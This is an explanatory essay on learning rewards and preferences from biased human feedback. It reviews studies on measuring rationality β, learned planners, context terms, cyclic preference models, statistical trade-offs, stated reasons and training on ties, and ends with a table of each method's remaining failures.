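In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where someone watching a robot decides when to halt it. They first give the person a practice goal, such as reaching squares of a certain colour, and collect feedback of each kind. Because they know the reward, only β is unknown, so for each kind they choose the value that makes the feedback most probable. They then use these values to infer rewards they don't know.

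In simulations with noisy but unbiased people, four practice goals with five pieces of feedback each were enough for an estimated β to work about as well as the true β. The default β of 1 worked much worse when people were very noisy.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. If someone picks an option worth one point less than the best, the probability of that choice under their true reward is at most e^(−β). That limit is 37 per cent at β = 1 but only 0.005 per cent at β = 10, so a single mistake can practically rule out the person's true reward, as it did for Chan and colleagues' short-sighted walker. If the person makes no mistakes, their true reward fits as well as any other at every β, and a low β only makes the algorithm less confident.

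In a small study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Using the measured β led to better rewards from demonstrations and no worse rewards from comparisons. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which feedback to request next, because the algorithm could then select comparisons instead of unreliable demonstrations.

But adjusting β can't correct a systematic bias, because β scales all differences in value by the same factor and never changes their direction. The person who resets their password on 70 per cent of visits does so even though typing it is worth 2.4 points more. With β at zero or above, the model predicts resets on at most 50 per cent of visits, so the best fit is β = 0. The algorithm will then no longer infer a desire to click "reset", but it will learn nothing else from this person either.

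Someone who forgets to log in on 40 per cent of visits gets a β of 0.17 if the analyst measures it on a site where being logged in is worth 10 points. If the analyst then applies that β to a site where being logged in is worth 100 points, the algorithm will again infer a value of 10, because the person forgets just as often there.

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β varied from one reward to another, and measuring it didn't help. Measuring β did help with short-sighted people and with people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but often much less than knowing the bias would have. For extremely short-sighted people, β was steady and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well, but many different rewards fitted that behaviour about equally well.

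The method also requires people to adopt a practice goal and make the same kinds of errors when pursuing it as they make when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside a laboratory.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner itself. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. If they know the rewards, they can adjust the network until its policies match people's behaviour. They can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward instead.

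Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both a person's rewards and how they plan from behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two further assumptions. In one version, the analyst knows the person's rewards on 7,000 maps, uses them to train a network to model the person's planning, and then infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps. In the other, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The analyst first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together.

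The researchers simulated rational, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident people, as well as two types of hyperbolic discounter, each with and without Boltzmann noise. They measured how much of the greatest possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward:

| What the network learned to imitate | Average over the 12 kinds of people |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational people | 67.0% |
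| Boltzmann-rational people | 79.7% |
| The actual people, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| The actual people, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| The actual people, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the extra assumptions matter. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, the network without these assumptions predicted rational people's actions correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near rationality. Yet the more accurate version had inferred a nearly worthless reward. Moving the walls didn't reveal this because the reward still worked with the network's own planner, though it was useless with a different one.

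The main drawback of a learned planner is that the network only approximates planning. When people were rational, an exact planner reached 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, while the network trained on known rewards reached 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will need a middle ground between learning from data and using what we already know about human biases.

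"Dwarfs" seems too strong a word for the paper's figures. Learning gained about 10 points over the better fixed assumption, and approximate planning lost about 11. The exact planner also assumed perfect rationality, and its score fell to 8.7 per cent for Boltzmann-rational people. But it did better than both learned planners for every kind of biased person without noise. An exact planner can therefore be more useful than a rough model of how people actually plan, even if it wrongly assumes they are perfectly rational.

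These simulated people each provided complete policies for thousands of maps, far more than a real person could. Shah and colleagues also think real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would make a learned planner harder to reuse.

### Adding a term for context or attention

If the analyst suspects a particular effect, it may be enough to add a term for it. In the headphone example, the model could be

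log-odds of B over A = u(B) − u(A) + c · (decoy on the menu) + w · (badge on B)

When the badge appears on 80 per cent of the menus with the decoy and 20 per cent of those without it, this model fits perfectly with c = 0.62 and w = 0, so the spurious taste for badges disappears. If the badge and the decoy always appear together, any c and w that add up to 0.62 fit equally well, and telling them apart requires new menus in which one appears without the other.

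The analyst also has to think of decoys in the first place. A more general model could let every product change the appeal of every other one, but with 20 products this adds as many as 380 terms to a model that had 19 gaps between scores. Using one shared term for all decoys would require less data, but Brendl and colleagues found that the decoy effect reverses for attributes such as colour.

Economists have fitted terms like this to real choices. Handel's model of health insurance includes a term for the default plan, which keeps inertia from being mistaken for a strong preference for comprehensive insurance. Barseghyan and colleagues' model of deductibles allows for distorted probabilities, which keeps misjudged risks from being mistaken for extreme risk aversion. Such terms don't identify the cause of the behavior, though, since the inertia in Handel's model could come from hassle or inattention.

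Limited attention is harder to add, because votes depend only on the product of attention and the difference in value. In Xing's model, a 60 per cent majority could mean a difference of two points that raters barely notice (β = 0.2) or a difference of one point that they notice better (β = 0.4). To separate the two, the analyst needs other evidence, such as response times or the same raters' verdicts after careful checking. Banerjee and colleagues identified the hazards that simulated drivers overlooked, but they gave the algorithm the drivers' true preferences. Mixture models and distributional preference learning are similarly limited, since they can represent disagreement without showing whether it comes from tastes or lapses.

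### Predicting pairs without a single score

No feature of a single answer can produce a cycle as long as each answer has one score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, therefore give each answer a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each answer is an arrow of length one on a plane, and

log-odds of A over B = λ · sin(angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise)

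where λ sets the strength of preferences. Place A, B and C 120 degrees apart and let λ be 1. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. This is the cycle that the Bradley–Terry model treated as noise. Longer lists of numbers combine several planes, and with enough of them the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

A network that takes both answers as input together can also represent cyclic preferences, but it must run 4,950 times to compare every pair among 100 answers, and its output may depend on which answer comes first. The general preference model processes each answer only once, and swapping two answers simply flips the sign of its log-odds.

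Zhang and colleagues built cycles of preferences from a dataset of AI feedback by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent right. This confirms the mathematics, since no ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right. It isn't evidence that human raters have such cycles.

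On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general model raised accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a small language model as its base, and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with a larger one. On a newer version of the test, with the same larger base, Bradley–Terry and the better of two general models scored almost the same. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, measured 70.10 per cent for Bradley–Terry and 70.08 per cent for the general model.

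Zhang and colleagues also trained chatbots with each kind of model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. In all four comparisons after the last round of training, chatbots trained with the general model had a higher win rate than those trained with Bradley–Terry, but a lower win rate after a correction for length. In one comparison, the general model's chatbot won 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent for Bradley–Terry, and its answers were 17 per cent longer. After the correction, the win rates were 36.1 and 40.0 per cent. A model that can represent more patterns of preference therefore doesn't necessarily rely less on length.

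Arrows have a further weakness. An arrow beats only those in the half-circle anticlockwise from it, so on a plane no fourth answer can beat all three members of the cycle above. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the arrows:

log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

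An answer with a high enough score can then beat everything in the cycle. The hybrid's accuracy was 70.95 per cent with the larger base model and 57.6 per cent with the smaller one. With the smaller model, Bradley–Terry reached 55.9 per cent and the better general model 56.4. These gains are hard to distinguish from the effects of small design choices, since removing one component of the hybrid changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

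The hybrid's scores also don't fully separate a ranking from the cycles. In theory the arrows should average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found that they don't, so the cyclic part may also contain some of the ranking.

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best answer for a chatbot to learn. Developers can instead train it towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For a symmetrical three-way cycle, this means giving each answer a third of the time. That is a reasonable compromise if the cycle reflects what people want, but if it comes from raters overlooking different things in different pairs, the chatbot will reproduce their oversights. A model that compares answers in pairs also can't represent the effect of a decoy, because it ignores any third option.

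### The statistical price of flexibility

A model that assumes less usually needs more data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with K answers to one prompt and n votes on every pair. They assume that true scores exist and that the chance of A beating B is one half plus the difference between their scores. One method estimates each pair's win rate separately. The other estimates a score for each answer from all its comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any win rate is at most

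separate pairs: √( ln(K(K − 1) / δ) / (2n) )

scores: √( 2(K − 1) · ln(2K / δ) / (nK²) )

The first limit exceeds the second by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of K. With 100 votes per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are 17 and 14 percentage points for four answers, and 25 and 4 points for 100 answers. The limit is lower for scores because every comparison that involves an answer helps to estimate its score.

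The largest error matters because training can push a chatbot towards answers that the model overrates. But these are upper limits, not measured errors. Zhang and colleagues' model also shares information between answers through their features instead of learning each pair separately, so its disadvantage is probably smaller. The comparison also assumes that scores fit the true preferences. If preferences cycle, the error from using scores doesn't shrink with more votes. In the earlier example with lopsided data, the fitted scores predicted 78 per cent for a pair whose true figure was 30 per cent.

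Which error is larger depends on how cyclic people's preferences are. The misfit Xing found in the Chatbot Arena votes was small, which suggests that a single score per item may often be better when data are scarce, though those votes ranked whole language models.

Additional votes could go first to the comparisons on which preference models disagree most. In their main experiment, Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and looked for comparisons on which the five disagreed. Together, the models contradicted a reference judge on 24.3 per cent of all held-out comparisons, but on 40.6 per cent of the tenth with the most disagreement. They also trained two language models to produce new comparisons, one to generate answers that cause disagreement and the other to generate answers that resist it.

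The reference judge was another language model, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works with human verdicts. Disagreement among the models also can't reveal a mistake they all share. If raters favour confident wording and all five models treat the raters' verdicts as rational, the models will probably agree that confident answers are better. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree on an incorrect preference.

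### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two options doesn't show which difference between them mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can fit all the choices using colour alone. The remedy is to record a reason with each choice, such as "the box is larger".

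A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. The method then splits each recording into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the verdict. The stricter version also penalises any difference in reward between the two recordings' remainders. If the reason concerns size, colour should have little effect on the reward.

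In a simulated test, the researchers trained reward models on images of robots handling cubes and then swapped the colours. On the picking task, a model trained on two tasks without reasons preferred the right cube only 17 per cent of the time, so it was mostly choosing by colour. With reasons, the figure was 71 per cent. With four training tasks, the figures were 96 per cent with reasons and 53 per cent without.

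Reasons also helped on a task the models hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained them on pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it behind a wall, then tested them on picking and placing without a wall. Accuracy was 66.3 per cent with reasons, 54.7 per cent without, and 55.3 per cent with a simpler method that used the same reasons but didn't split the recordings. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People may not need to explain every verdict, since in another test a model with reasons for only a quarter of its comparisons did much better than one without any.

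Hwang and colleagues generated these reasons automatically. They calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the verdict, and components that contributed more were more likely to be chosen as the reason. They acknowledge that reasons from real people may be noisy and costly to collect.

People can also sincerely give reasons that they invented after the fact. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. If one of them chose such an answer and had to explain why, they might write "it is more accurate". A reward model trained on that explanation would attribute the choice to accuracy and might learn to treat confident wording as a sign of accuracy. Asking for reasons may also change the choice itself, as Simonson's work suggests.

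The reasons people give for their choices are best treated as hypotheses. If someone says they chose the red box for its size, the analyst can test this by offering a choice between a large blue box and a small red one before using the reason in training. This check is much harder for chatbot answers, because accuracy and confidence are difficult to vary separately and the rater may be unable to judge accuracy at all.

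### Training on ties

Developers who already know that a feature shouldn't matter can train the reward model to ignore it. They take an answer, change only that feature, and add the two versions to the training data as a pair, with the winner chosen at random. The average loss on such a pair is lowest when the model gives both versions the same score. If the model gives emojis a bonus, for example, training on pairs that differ only in emojis pushes the bonus towards zero.

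Moya and colleagues study which ties are worth adding. The model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two versions equally, so one of their methods picks the ties whose two versions have the largest gap in score. They tested it on a small language model with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and details such as the building's age were positively correlated with quality in training but negatively in the test. In the other, safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 selected ties, accuracy on the reversed data was 92.1 per cent for hotels and 68.4 per cent for emojis, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 per cent with 500 ties picked at random.

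Adding ties dilutes a bias in the raters' verdicts but does not remove it. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over an equally good cautious one 62 per cent of the time, so the model gives confidence a bonus of 0.5. If developers add one tie for each comparison, the confident answer wins 56 per cent of the combined data, and the bonus falls to 0.25. Nine ties per comparison would reduce it to 0.05.

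The method also depends on edits that leave the value of an answer unchanged. Removing emojis is easy, but shortening an answer may remove useful detail, and making it sound more confident may hide real uncertainty. Someone has to decide which differences don't matter, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. If raters value detail and developers label long and short answers as equally good, the reward model will unlearn a real preference.

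| Remedy | Added assumption | Evidence | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure β for each kind of feedback | People err in the same way when pursuing a practice goal | Simulations and seven people | Errors with a direction |
| Learn the planner | Stable planning, plus known rewards or near-rationality | Simulated grids | Approximate planning; needs a lot of data |
| Add context or attention terms | The analyst knows which effect to include | Insurance choices; simulated drivers | Omitted effects; terms with several meanings |
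| Predict pairs without a single score | Answers' features determine pairwise preferences | Constructed cycles; small or mixed gains on benchmarks | Reproduces raters' mistakes; may need more data |
| Train on stated reasons | The reasons are the real causes | Simulated robots with generated reasons | Reasons invented after the fact |
| Train on ties | Edits leave the value of an answer unchanged | Artificial hotel and emoji tasks | Unlisted features; suppressed real wants |
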